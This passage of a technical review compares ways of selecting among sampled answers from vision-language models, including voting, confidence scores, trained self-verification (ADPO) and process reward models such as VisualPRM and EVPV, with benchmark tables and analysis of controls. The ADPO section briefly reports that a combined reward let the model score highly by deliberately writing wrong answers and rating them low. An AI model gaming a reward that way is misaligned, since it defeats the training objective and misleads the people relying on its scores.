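where *n(c)* is the number of step-by-step answers that give *c*, and *ρ_m(c)* is the share of the four short answers to altered image *m* that give *c*. The main experiments set *λ* to 2, so each short answer is worth half a vote. Suppose that in the ViLP example 16 of the 24 short answers were "leaf" and eight were "seed". "Leaf" would score 3 + 8 = 11 and "seed" 5 + 4 = 9, so the method would overturn the vote.

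Unlike plain voting over the eight step-by-step answers, this method both alters the images and adds 24 short answers. Zheng and Kurban therefore ran a format-matched control, which adds 24 short answers about the unaltered image and takes a vote over all 32. The results are averages over three runs with Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Benchmark | Vote over 8 step-by-step answers | With 24 short answers, altered images | With 24 short answers, original image |
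|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA | 54.4% | 86.2% | 87.6% |
| MathVision | 25.6% | 26.0% | 25.3% |
| MMMU | 49.5% | 50.3% | 50.1% |
| ViLP | 53.2% | 52.3% | 53.7% |

On TextVQA, which asks about text in photographs, short answers to the unaltered image gained more than the perturbation method's apparent 31.8 points. On ViLP, the benchmark best suited to the idea, altering the images made results slightly worse, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 2.2 points below the control. Across the three runs, the method corrected only 13 of the 834 ViLP questions that the control answered wrongly.

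The control isn't a perfect match, because its short answers count as full votes and those in the perturbation method count as half. Setting *λ* to 4 makes the weights equal, but the perturbation method still has no consistent advantage. At that setting, it scores 89.0% on TextVQA, slightly above the control, and 52.0% on ViLP, further below it.

The short answers depended on the image. In an earlier single run, replacing the altered images with blank ones cut accuracy on TextVQA from 87.7% to 7.9%. But a model can use the image and still misread it the same way in every version. Zheng and Kurban found that on TextVQA and ViLP, the model repeated an answer much more often when an alteration kept the relevant evidence than when it removed that evidence. Yet this difference barely predicted which questions the method would get right when the control got them wrong.

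### What a fair comparison needs

A selector should be compared with voting over the same number of answers in the same format. Otherwise, a better generator prompt can look like a better selector. The TextVQA gain is too large to come from extra answers alone, because voting over 16 step-by-step answers gained an average of only 2 to 4 points over a single answer in Tong and colleagues' experiments.

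The size of the format effect depends on the model and the task. Adding short answers to the original image raised LLaVA-OneVision-7B's TextVQA score from 78.8% to 81.3%, a much smaller change than Qwen's. Qwen's step-by-step answers may have scored lower because of the 256-token limit or because the scoring required a match with an annotator's wording. On MathVision and MMMU, the format made little difference to either model.

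Pools with the same number of answers can also require different amounts of computation. Zheng and Kurban allowed 256 tokens for a step-by-step answer and 64 for a short one, so 32 step-by-step answers could require far more computation than their mixed pool.

Answer format can also distort the selector's scores. On TextVQA, choosing the answer with Qwen's highest self-certainty score gave 47.1%, close to the 54.4% from voting over step-by-step answers and far below the 87.6% from voting over the mixed pool. Step-by-step answers may have scored higher because of how they were written. Confidence scores are easier to interpret when every candidate has the same format.

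If the selector is a second model, it may just answer the question itself, so the comparison needs one more control. *Selecting or Solving?* tests for this by asking the second model the same questions without the candidates. On TempCompass, another video benchmark, Muse Spark 1.1 scored 87.2% when choosing among Qwen3.5-27B's candidates, eight points above the vote. It scored about one point higher without the candidates, so the gain came from using a better model, and the candidates added nothing.

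On Video-Holmes, the strongest judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, did benefit from the candidates. It scored 54.1% alone and 62.0% when choosing from the pool, compared with 58.9% for the vote. However, this scoring also credited correct answers that were not among the candidates. When only answers from the pool counted, the judge's lead over voting was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

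### Adding attention to confidence

*VisConf* (Usman, Ayub and colleagues, 2026) improves slightly on voting when every selector works from the same answers. It combines confidence with a measure of how much the model attends to the image. At each step, a model gives different weights, called attention, to the image, the prompt and the text it has already written. VisConf averages the image's share of attention over the whole answer to get *V*. It also rescales self-certainty relative to the other candidates in the pool and averages it to get *C*. An answer's score is *V* × *C*, so both must be high for it to rank highly.

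The selector then holds a vote in which an answer of rank *r* among *N* candidates has the weight

$$w = \frac{N-r}{N-1}.$$

With eight candidates, the weights run from 1 down to 0 and add up to 4. If the three "leaf" answers ranked first, third and fourth, they would have a combined weight of 2.29 and beat the five "seed" answers at 1.71. If they ranked second, fifth and sixth, they would have 1.57 and lose.

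Usman and colleagues drew 32 step-by-step answers per question from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, InternVL3-8B and Gemma4-E2B on MathVista, MMMU-Pro and MMStar. MMMU-Pro is a harder version of MMMU that leaves out questions models can answer reliably without the image. The table averages results over all three models, all three benchmarks and pools of 8, 16 and 32 answers.

| Selector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One answer at random | 50.8% |
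| Highest self-certainty | 52.8% |
| Highest VisConf score | 53.8% |
| Majority voting | 55.4% |
| Vote weighted by self-certainty, best setting | 55.7% |
| Vote weighted by VisConf rank | 56.4% |

The weighted vote beat majority voting by 0.98 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.18. It also beat the strongest competing method, a rank-weighted vote based on an earlier attention score, by 0.49 points.

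In tests on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the score ranked a correct answer above a wrong one to the same question only 55% of the time, compared with 53% for confidence or attention alone. That weakness explains why returning the top-scoring answer does worse than voting, and why the score is useful mainly for deciding close votes.

When the wrong candidates all give the same answer, weighting votes by rank can select the correct answer only if at least 3 of 8 candidates, or 10 of 32, give it, even if those candidates rank at the top. The results for InternVL3-8B with 32 candidates are consistent with this limit. The gain over voting was about 1 point when one to four candidates were correct and 12 points when 13 to 15 were. Across 4,230 questions, VisConf corrected 110 of the vote's mistakes and introduced 53 new ones.

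One new mistake came from a question about whether there were fewer gray cars than small metallic minivans. The correct answer led by 17 votes to 15, but VisConf ranked enough of the wrong answers highly to reverse the result. Attention to the cars did not mean the model had counted them correctly. Usman and colleagues didn't test how their score changes with a blank image, so it is unclear how well the score measures dependence on the image.

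The comparison controls for format and number of answers, but it has no short-answer condition, so it can't show whether adding some short answers would have helped as much. Reading the attention weights added almost no time with 8 or 16 answers and about 18% with 32.

### Training one model to answer and to score itself

Self-verification may work better if the model is trained to do it. In *Unified Generation and Self-Verification for Vision-Language Models via Advantage Decoupled Preference Optimization*, Qiu, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2-VL-7B to end each response with a score from 0 to 1 for how likely its answer was to be correct. At test time, the system samples several responses and returns the one with the highest score.

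Rewarding the score for matching the outcome failed quickly. Most rewarded answers were correct, so the model learned to give almost everything a score of 1 within 17 training steps. The method, called ADPO, instead compares responses to the same question. For response *i* with score *s_i* and correctness *z_i* (1 or 0), the reward is

$$R_i = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}_i|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{C}_i}\mathbb{1}\big[(s_i-s_j)(z_i-z_j)>0\big],$$

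where *C_i* is the set of responses with the opposite outcome. If a correct response has a score of 0.6 and four wrong ones have 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8, the correct response earns a reward of 3/4.

Adding this reward to the one for correct answers let the model earn a high total by writing an obviously wrong answer and giving it a low score. ADPO therefore applies the answer reward only to the reasoning and answer tokens, and the scoring reward only to the score tokens.

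Qiu and colleagues mainly compare ADPO with voting over answers from a model trained only to answer, so both the generator and the selector differ. In the table below, the ADPO model is always the generator.

| Pool size | MathVista, voting | MathVista, own scores | MMMU, voting | MMMU, own scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 63.3% | 64.8% | 50.7% | 50.8% |
| 8 | 64.0% | 65.0% | 51.8% | 52.1% |
| 12 | 64.6% | 65.3% | 51.2% | 52.3% |

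With eight answers on MathVista, the advantage over voting falls from 2.1 points in the main comparison to 1.0 point here, which is ten questions out of 1,000. The model's own scores gave better results in all six comparisons, a more consistent record than that of any untrained self-verifier in this section, but the margins are small.

The scores also separated correct from wrong MathVista answers only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.522. They worked less well on another model's answers. When ADPO scored eight MathVista answers from the model trained only to answer, its choices were right 60.5% of the time, compared with 62.9% for voting. ADPO may therefore have learned something about its own answers that doesn't carry over to checking images in general.

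The comparison in the table keeps the number and format of answers constant, but again has no short-answer control. ADPO's main practical advantage is speed. With eight answers, it took 2.6 seconds per question, while a separate round of judging took 5.6 seconds and voting took 2.1.

### Checking one answer in several ways

The wording of a verification prompt can matter as much as the choice of selector. *When to Rethink* asked Qwen2.5-VL-3B to accept or reject its own first answer and to try again after a rejection. Changing only the prompt raised accuracy on VQA, a set of questions about photographs, from 47.2% to 52.4%. One prompt did best on both VQA and ScienceQA, but two others tied for first on TableVQA, a set of questions about images of tables. Having the model write its own checking questions didn't solve the problem, and accuracy fell as it wrote more of them.

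The study's method, MOTIVE, checks each answer with five prompts, which ask whether the answer is correct overall, whether visible evidence supports it, whether the evidence it would require is present, whether it fits the whole scene, and whether it contains a mistake. The system averages the five probabilities of "yes" and accepts the answer if the average is at least 0.5. Otherwise the model generates another answer, up to three in total. The model is trained to make both the separate probabilities and their average match whether the answer is correct.

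Averaging helps most when the checks make different errors. If each check has error variance of at most *σ*² and the correlation between their errors is at most *ρ*, the average of *K* checks has an expected squared error of at most

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{K}\right).$$

With five checks and *ρ* = 0.5, the variance of the average is 0.6*σ*². This assumes that the checks are right on average. If the model misreads the image, all five may err in the same direction, and averaging won't correct that.

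In an experiment that used five prompts in every condition, accuracy generally rose as distinct prompts replaced copies of the same one, though the gains levelled off. This gives some support for using different prompts. It also fits the same study's finding that larger outside judges generally help, since both changes should make the verdict more reliable.

Across five benchmarks and three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, MOTIVE averaged 7 to 8 points above voting and 2.6 to 3.0 points above ADPO. These gains are much larger than VisConf's, but the comparison with voting is less informative because MOTIVE trains the model and the voting baseline does not. A test meant to isolate the effect of training on answers alone doesn't clarify this comparison, because its published figures are identical to the untrained model's on every benchmark.

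The benefit of combining prompts is also hard to isolate. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B, MOTIVE scored 2.25 points higher on average than the best single-prompt version. But the single-prompt scores exactly match those from the earlier prompt comparison, which involved no training, on the three benchmarks the two tests share. The difference may therefore reflect training as well as the extra prompts.

*When to Rethink* reports equal decoding budgets "unless otherwise specified" but doesn't give the number of answers and checks for each method. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B, MOTIVE generated an average of 2.29 answers per question and ran five checks on each, for an average of more than 11 checks per question. The paper includes no format-matched control. MOTIVE also differs from best-of-N because the model receives its rejected attempt before generating the next one.

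## Trained verifiers for multimodal reasoning

A separate verifier can learn to recognise mistakes from labelled solutions, but labelling them by hand is slow. For one test set of visual reasoning problems, 13 people needed three days to label 26,950 steps as right, wrong or neutral. At that rate, labelling the two million steps used to train VisualPRM, a widely tested visual verifier, would have taken one person about 2,900 working days. Developers therefore get most of their labels from models, and the labelling method affects which mistakes the verifier learns to find.

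### Labelling a step by where it leads

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *VisualPRM*, adapted an automatic method from text-only mathematics to train a process reward model (PRM). They drew four solutions to each question from InternVL2.5 models and split each solution into at most 12 steps. From the end of each step, a model then wrote 16 continuations to a final answer. The value of step *i* is the share that reach the correct answer:

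$$v_i = \frac{\text{continuations from step } i \text{ that reach the correct answer}}{16}$$

A step counts as correct if its value is above zero, so one success in 16 is enough. The finished dataset has about 400,000 solutions, and around 10% of their steps count as incorrect.

The value measures whether a model can still reach the right answer from a step, not whether the step is true. In the mugs example, a step that counts six red mugs would get a positive label if a single continuation recounted them correctly, or miscounted the green ones by the same amount. With 16 continuations, a step that leaves each a 10% chance of success gets a positive label 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶), and random guessing among four options would almost always get one.

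However, a stricter rule that required more than a quarter of a step's continuations to succeed made the verifier's selections about one point less accurate. Correct steps can also be labeled wrong. In one published training example, the question asks for the date in a letter that contains "11/20". The final answer "11/20" has a value of zero, presumably because the reference answer is in a different format.

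VisualPRM has 8 billion parameters and learns to predict a plus or minus sign for each step, given the image, the question and the steps so far. At test time, the probability of a plus sign is the step's score, and a candidate's score is the average over its *T* steps:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} P(+ \mid \text{image, question, steps } 1 \text{ to } i)$$

Averaging a candidate's step scores gave slightly higher accuracy than taking the minimum (41.1% against 40.4%), even though an average can hide a single serious error. For example, suppose one candidate miscounts the mugs in its second step and scores 0.95, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.90, while another scores 0.75 on every step. The first has the higher average (0.76), but the second has the higher minimum. Taking the maximum gave only 35.9% accuracy, because most candidates open with a step that scores close to 1.

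For comparison, Wang and colleagues trained an outcome reward model on nearly the same data. They merged the steps of each solution into one and gave it a single label.

### What VisualPRM adds to a vote

The main tests used best-of-8 on seven benchmarks of mathematics, logic and academic subjects, including MathVista, MathVision and MMMU. VisualPRM raised InternVL2.5-8B's average accuracy from 32.8% to 41.2%, a gain of 8.4 points. The gain was 5.9 points for InternVL2.5-78B, which reached 51.9%, and 3.7 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

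Much of this improvement is available without a verifier. Majority voting over eight answers from InternVL2.5-8B gained 6.0 points, so VisualPRM added 2.4. Its lead over both alternatives was wider with 128 candidates:

| Candidates from InternVL2.5-8B | Majority voting | Outcome reward model | VisualPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 38.8% | 39.7% | 41.2% |
| 32 | 41.0% | 40.0% | 42.7% |
| 64 | 40.9% | 40.4% | 43.5% |
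| 128 | 40.9% | 39.7% | 44.0% |

VisualPRM did slightly better with eight candidates than voting did with 128. The outcome reward model stopped improving on this generator, though it kept improving up to 128 candidates on MiniCPM-V2.6. Voting won on one of the seven benchmarks, DynaMath, by 22.6% to 19.4% with 128 candidates. DynaMath scores a model on its worst result across several versions of each question, which may favour a selector that gives more consistent answers.

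Wang and colleagues don't report coverage, so it is unclear how many of the remaining errors a better selector could correct. Their best-of-8 accuracy peaked at 41.1% with a sampling temperature of 0.7 and fell to 38.6% at 1.3, where the candidates were more varied but less often correct.

VisualPRM also helps on problems without images, raising InternVL2.5-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 56.8% to 66.2%, a larger gain than its average on the visual benchmarks. It has evidently learned to find errors in written reasoning, so its gains on visual benchmarks are weak evidence that it checks candidates against the image.

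### Why an untrained critic fails

Prompting an ordinary VLM to judge the steps barely improved accuracy. When InternVL2.5-8B judged its own candidates, accuracy was 33.2%, compared with 33.0% for a random choice. The 78-billion-parameter version reached only 34.2%. Both gave most solutions similar scores because they marked most steps as correct.

The same bias appears on the human-marked test set, where InternVL2.5-8B had an F1 of 76.8 for correct steps and 19.2 for incorrect ones. Its average of 48.0 is below the 50 that random guessing gets. VisualPRM averaged 62.0, slightly above GPT-4o at 60.3. A verifier can therefore improve selection even if it misjudges many individual steps, perhaps because some of its errors cancel out across a whole solution.

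In *MM-Verify*, Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained MM-Verifier, an outcome reward model based on Qwen2-VL-7B that writes out a check of the solution before giving a verdict. GPT-4o wrote the first example checks, and Sun and colleagues kept those whose verdict matched the reference answer. They trained the verifier on these examples, had it write more checks, filtered those the same way, and used them in a second round of training.

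On MathVista, MM-Verifier beat voting by 0.4 to 5.2 points in all nine comparisons, across three generators and pools of 4, 8 and 12 answers. Untrained Qwen2-VL judges with 7 and 72 billion parameters did worse than voting in 16 of 18 comparisons, so training mattered much more than size. But the filter for MM-Verifier's training data compares only final answers, so the verifier can learn from solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, as Cobbe and colleagues' verifier did.

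### Perception errors need their own labels

Labels based on final answers don't show whether an error came from misreading the image or from faulty reasoning. *Training Vision-Language Process Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Reasoning* (Ong, Pala and colleagues, 2025) describes two verifiers, Qwen-VL-PRM-3B and Qwen-VL-PRM-7B, trained on 290,000 solutions whose steps were judged individually. GPT-4.1 wrote the solutions, first describing the image and then reasoning from the description. o4-mini judged each step in turn and stopped at the first error.

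About 86% of the labelled errors were in the image descriptions. That figure mostly reflects abstract pattern puzzles, which accounted for over two-thirds of the solutions. For questions about ordinary photographs, the share was 59%.

To test the verifiers on perception alone, Ong and colleagues paired 1,000 correct image descriptions with copies that each contained one subtle error. The 3B and 7B verifiers had F1 scores of 66.8 and 70.3. Versions trained without solutions containing perception errors both scored 33.3, the score a verifier gets by accepting every description. A verifier that does this has a false acceptance rate of 1 for errors of this kind, and its precision ceiling is no higher than the accuracy of a random candidate.

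Leaving out solutions with perception errors also made selection worse. Average accuracy on four benchmarks fell by 2.3 to 3.1 points for generators with 7 and 12 billion parameters, and by 0.5 to 1.6 points for those with 27 and 32 billion. Some of the drop may be due to having fewer examples of errors of any kind, since leaving out these solutions removed most of them.

Ong and colleagues found that o4-mini's labels produced better verifiers than labels from sampled continuations. For incorrect solutions, the two methods agreed only about 20% of the time. Judging a step directly can catch a misreading that a later continuation happens to correct, but it also adds any visual mistakes o4-mini makes to the labels.

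*Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents URSA, a training framework that also labels steps for both logical correctness and consistency with the image. URSA then uses the verifier's scores as rewards when training the generator. The trained generator beat GPT-4o by an average of 2.7% on six benchmarks, but that result doesn't measure how well the verifier selects among candidates.

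### Scoring whole answers instead of steps

A PRM can score partial answers to choose each next step, score every step of a finished answer and average the results, or give the finished answer a single score. Ong and colleagues compared all three methods with voting on MMMU, MathVista and two sets of visual puzzles. The table gives average accuracy.

| Selection method | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemma3-12B | Gemma3-27B |
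|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 50.2% | 47.7% | 51.3% |
| Majority voting | 53.5% | 53.2% | 59.7% |
| Choosing each step, 7B verifier | 51.7% | 52.1% | 58.9% |
| Average of step scores, 7B verifier | 51.0% | 52.7% | 57.5% |
| One score per answer, 7B verifier | 54.0% | 55.5% | 59.2% |
| One score per answer, 3B verifier | 53.4% | 54.4% | 59.7% |

Both step-based methods performed worse than voting with every generator. Choosing each step commits the generator to a path before its consequences are clear, and averaging step scores accepted too many wrong answers. Giving each answer a single score worked better, even though the verifiers were trained on individual steps, probably because the complete solution gives more context.

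The published averages for this last method are slightly higher than those in the table (54.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the 7B verifier) because they use, for each benchmark, the better result from two verifiers trained on different versions of the data. The table includes only the verifiers trained on the full dataset. With those verifiers, the method clearly outperforms voting only for Gemma3-12B.

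A single score doesn't work better than averaged step scores for every verifier. When Ong and colleagues tested VisualPRM both ways, averaging the step scores did about one point better for three of the four generators.

### How large the verifier needs to be

The 3B verifier selected answers nearly as well as the 7B one. It was better at finding wrong steps in Wang and colleagues' human-labeled test set (61.9 against 58.6) but worse at finding false image descriptions. Between 3B and 7B parameters, the training data seems to matter more than model size.

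Verifier size mattered more in *CaVe-VLM-CoT* (Rao, Raza and Ramachandram, 2026), which used an untrained verifier. The system retrieves documents, writes a solution with citations and uses a VLM to check each cited claim. If the check finds a serious error, the system searches for new evidence and tries again, up to three attempts in total, rather than ranking a pool of candidates. On ScienceQA, the pipeline scored 70.4% without the checking stages. Adding them raised the score by 4.3 points with an 8-billion-parameter verifier and by 16.7 points with a 32-billion-parameter one.

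Rao and colleagues attribute the difference to more reliable verdicts, but the larger verifier's decisions to accept or reject were correct only 52.5% of the time, close to chance. The smaller verifier's decisions were correct 9.9% of the time, yet accuracy still rose. The verifier also proposes its own answer, which can override the original. The larger verifier, as the largest model in the system, may therefore have improved accuracy partly by solving the questions itself.

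### Testing the gains elsewhere

VisualPRM's gains shrank when Ong and colleagues applied it to other generators. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaging its step scores raised accuracy by 2.1 points on MMMU and 0.3 on MathVista, compared with 3.6 and 2.5 in the original study. With Qwen2.5-VL-32B and two Gemma3 models, MMMU accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 points.

Results looked much better on PuzzleVQA, one of the puzzle sets. VisualPRM raised Gemma3-27B's accuracy from 50.8% to 64.8%, and Ong and colleagues' 7B verifier raised it to 67.6%. They interpret such gains as evidence that a verifier brings out hidden reasoning ability. But majority voting reached 69.8%, so sampling several answers and choosing the most common one was enough to bring out that ability.

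The largest test of transfer comes from *Nika at ImageCLEF 2026 Task on Multimodal Reasoning* (Baxevanakis and Yang, 2026), which describes the winning entry in a competition on visual exam questions. The test used 4,651 multiple-choice questions in 11 languages, each shown as an image. Baxevanakis and Yang drew eight answers per question from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from the newer Qwen3.5-4B. When no answer had at least five of the eight votes, two selectors, Qwen-VL-PRM-7B and a generative critic, could overrule the vote. The critic was the generator itself, which rated each solution on three criteria.

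Neither selector beat voting with both generators. Compared with voting, the PRM scored 0.45 points higher with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a difference that was not statistically significant, and 0.09 points lower with Qwen3.5-4B. The critic scored the same as voting with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.47 points lower with Qwen3.5-4B.

This happened because the scores barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. The critic gave 40% of solutions the same score, 0.75, and its average was 0.71 for correct solutions and 0.69 for incorrect ones. When the PRM's top-scoring answer replaced the voted one, it led the runner-up by an average of 0.049 if the change was right and 0.048 if it was wrong, so a threshold on that lead couldn't have separated the good changes from the bad ones.

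Baxevanakis and Yang also used the PRM to guide a beam search, which scored 0.39 points below voting on the same questions and used 8.7 times as much compute. The PRM's scores for reasoning steps averaged 0.85, which left little room to tell good steps from bad. On 72% of questions, every surviving path ended in the same answer. The generator also described the image first and then reasoned from the description alone, so it could not recover details the description left out. The result is therefore weaker evidence about guided search in general.

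Changing the generator made far more difference. With the same settings, voting scored 66.4% with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 77.8% with Qwen3.5-4B, a gain of 11.4 points from a smaller but newer model.

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how accurate voting already is. The table orders the main comparisons, most of which use eight candidates, by voting accuracy. For Qwen-VL-PRM-7B, it uses the results with one score per answer.

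| Verifier | Generator | Test | Voting | Verifier's change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualPRM | MiniCPM-V2.6 | Seven benchmarks | 33.2% | +4.3 |
| VisualPRM | InternVL2.5-8B | Seven benchmarks | 38.8% | +2.4 |
| MM-Verifier | Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | MathVista | 48.3% | +3.8 |
| Qwen-VL-PRM-7B | Gemma3-12B | Four benchmarks | 53.2% | +2.4 |
| Qwen-VL-PRM-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Four benchmarks | 53.5% | +0.4 |
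| Qwen-VL-PRM-7B | Gemma3-27B | Four benchmarks | 59.7% | −0.4 |
| MM-Verifier | Qwen2-VL-7B | MathVista | 61.1% | +1.4 |
| Qwen-VL-PRM-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Exam questions | 65.6% | +0.5 |
| Qwen-VL-PRM-7B | Qwen3.5-4B | Exam questions | 81.5% | −0.1 |

The verifier's advantage tends to shrink as the vote improves. Let *A* be the accuracy of the vote, *c* the probability that the verifier corrects a wrong vote, and *d* the probability that it spoils a right one. Using the verifier changes accuracy by

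$$(1-A)\,c - A\,d,$$

which is positive only if *A* is below *c*/(*c* + *d*). In the last row, the PRM corrected 51 of about 861 wrong votes and spoiled 55 of about 3,790 right ones, so *c* was 5.9% and *d* was 1.5%. It was four times as likely to correct a wrong vote as to spoil a right one, but it needed a vote that was less than 80% accurate to come out ahead.

The verifiers in these rows also differ in how closely their training matches the task. VisualPRM was trained on many mathematics problems, and most of its seven benchmarks test mathematics. Qwen-VL-PRM-7B was trained mainly on abstract puzzles, with little training relevant to school subjects in 11 languages. Matching the verifier's training to the generator seems to matter less. VisualPRM was trained on InternVL solutions, but its lead over voting was larger with MiniCPM-V2.6 as the generator.

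Ahmadpour, Meighani and colleagues (2025), in *Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning*, found that voting beat best-of-N by 4 to 7 points for three open models on MathVista. On MMMU, with Gemini 2 as a prompted verifier, best-of-N beat voting by 1.9 and 0.4 points for two of those models and did worse by 3.4 points for the third. Judging by the percentages, each benchmark had about 210 questions, so the two leads amount to four questions and one question. These results don't support the study's conclusion that external verification gives open models their most reliable gains.

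The study's example scoring rule averages the scores of candidates that share an answer and ignores how many there are. Two candidates with scores of 1 and 0.5 average 0.75, so they would lose to a single candidate with 0.8. The choice of verifier is also a problem, because Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 61.0% on MMMU by itself, while the best result for an open model with Gemini's help was 47.1%.

The improvement attributed to a verifier also depends on the baseline. Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis (2026), in *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models*, tested 13 models without a separate verifier. On WeMath, a mathematics benchmark, Qwen3-VL-2B scored 35.5% when answering directly, 55.9% with one step-by-step answer and 64.3% with a vote over several. Comparing a verifier only with the direct answer would attribute all of that improvement to the verifier. Allowing longer answers can also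 raise accuracy without a verifier. In the exam study, doubling the limit on each answer from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-4B's vote by 3.7 points, because fewer answers were cut off before reaching a conclusion.

Step-by-step candidates can also be a poor starting point for questions that depend mainly on visual perception. On RealWorldQA, a benchmark of spatial understanding, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 70.2% when answering directly but 66.0% with a vote over step-by-step answers. A verifier that beat the vote by three percentage points would still be less accurate than answering directly. On HallusionBench, which tests hallucination, voting over step-by-step answers raised Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy from 70.7% to 75.0% but lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 72.0% to 71.1%.

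## Checking the visual claims inside each candidate

A verifier can misread an image just as a generator can. In an example from *Grounding the Score* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026), VisualPRM rewarded a fluent solution step about a "cylindrical hole", although the solid in the figure has no hole. Such a false visual premise can mislead a verifier about the whole solution, because the steps that follow from it may be logical. One remedy is to check the claims about the image separately from the reasoning that depends on them.

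### How often verifiers accept false premises

In *TIM-PRM*, Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) inspected a random sample of steps that VisualPRM had misjudged. Of the 57 errors they classified, VisualPRM had accepted false descriptions of the image in 20 and wrong formulas or facts in 8. Most of the others were sound steps that it had scored too low, including 19 opening steps that only restated the problem. False descriptions of the image were therefore the most common kind of wrong step that VisualPRM accepted, though the sample is small.

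VisualPRM uses the image when it scores solutions. In *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) paired correct solutions with copies that contained one false claim about the image. VisualPRM gave the correct version a higher score in 85% of pairs, averaged over four datasets, compared with 65% for GPT-4o and 87% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. A judge that ignored the image would do so in at most about 50% of pairs. Two of the four datasets had only 16 and 22 questions.

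Telling a correct response from a copy with one false claim is easier than ranking a real pool of candidates. The two versions are otherwise the same, so even a tiny penalty for the false claim ranks the correct one higher. Candidates in a real pool differ in many other ways that affect their scores, and a small penalty may not outweigh those differences.

Khanbayov and Kurban also edited the images to make the false claims true, then checked whether the verdicts changed. Llama-3.2-Vision preferred the correct solution in every ScienceQA pair, but its net response to the edited images was zero. An unchanged verdict alone therefore doesn't show that a judge ignores images, because it may have missed the edit.

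### Asking an open question about the image

Kuang and colleagues argue that reading a claim biases the verifier towards accepting it. To check a step claiming that "the graph is a parabola", their verifier, TIM-PRM, queries a separate tool for the graph's shape without mentioning a parabola, then compares the reply with the step. The judge in *MJ1* (2026) follows a similar order when comparing two answers. It describes the images first, then splits both answers into claims and checks them against its description.

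On the human-marked test set for reasoning steps, the 8-billion-parameter version of TIM-PRM scored an F1 of 61.7, and untrained Qwen3-VL-8B scored 61.1. VisualPRM scored 55.9 in the TIM-PRM study but 62.0 in its own, so it is unclear whether TIM-PRM is better. The results are more encouraging at 2 billion parameters, where TIM-PRM scored 60.3 and untrained Qwen3-VL-2B scored 51.1.

Asking questions about individual steps also takes a lot of compute when there are many candidates. TIM-PRM calls its tool for about 21% of steps, so eight candidates with ten steps each would need about 17 calls.

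### Checking a list of facts once

Explicit Visual Premise Verification (EVPV), the method in *Grounding the Score*, reads the image once per question and reuses the result for every candidate. It works in four stages:

1. The generator writes its solution in steps and states the visual fact that each step depends on, if any. These statements form a checklist.
2. A separate 7-billion-parameter VLM, the extractor, reads the image and the question but not the solutions. It lists measurements, relations and the way parts fit together, with a confidence for each fact.
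3. A matching rule compares each claim on the checklist with the list of facts and gives it a support score between 0 and 1.
4. The system combines the support scores into one reliability score for the candidate, which determines how much its step rewards count.

For a claim about a number, the support equals the confidence of the matching fact if the two values are within 15% of each other. It is 0 if they are further apart or the list has no matching fact. For other claims, support depends on how many words the claim shares with a fact of the same type. A claim the system can't parse gets 0.5.

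Suppose the extractor lists five red mugs with a confidence of 0.9. Candidate 1's claim of five gets a support of 0.9, while candidate 2's claim of six gets 0, because an error of one in six exceeds the 15% tolerance. But if the extractor listed six mugs, a claim of seven would pass, because one in seven is below 15%. The published rule for relations also ignores word order, so "A is greater than B" fully matches "B is greater than A".

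The reliability of a candidate with *M* claims is close to the geometric mean of their support scores *p₁* to *p_M*:

$$r = \exp\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\log(p_j+\epsilon)\right)$$

The constant *ε*, one in a million, avoids taking the logarithm of zero. Support scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.05 give *r* ≈ 0.34, well below their ordinary average of 0.62. One low score should reduce *r* sharply because a single misread fact can invalidate a solution.

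### What the gate does to a score

The verifier gives each step a reward *R* between −1 and 1. If the step depends on the image, EVPV multiplies the reward by a gate. With a threshold of 0.5 and a sharpness of 10, this gives

$$R' = \frac{R}{1+e^{-10(r-0.5)}}.$$

At *r* = 0.34, the gate is about 0.17, so it cuts a reward from 0.8 to 0.14. It also weakens a deserved penalty from −0.8 to −0.14. Steps that don't depend on the image keep their original rewards.

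EVPV ranks the candidates by rescaling each step's reward to between 0 and 1 and taking the geometric mean. The table shows the effect on two invented candidates, each with three steps that depend on the image.

| Step rewards before the gate | Score without the gate | Score with the gate at *r* = 0.34 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| 0.8, 0.8, −0.8 | 0.43 | 0.52 |

The gate lowers the first candidate's score, as intended. But it raises the score of the second candidate, in which the verifier had found an error, because that candidate's premises are unreliable. The second candidate would then outrank one with the same error but well-supported claims, whose score would stay at about 0.44. Reducing only the positive rewards would avoid this.

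### Better verdicts on individual steps

Wang, Guan and colleagues trained a verifier, EVPV-PRM, on 19,490 solutions from VisualPRM's training data. It had an F1 of 67.5 on the human-marked steps, compared with 62.0 for VisualPRM and 58.6 for Qwen-VL-PRM-7B. They also attached EVPV to other judges without retraining them:

| Judge | F1 alone | F1 with EVPV |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 53.6 | 54.3 |
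| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 57.2 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 58.5 | 65.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.1 | 68.6 |

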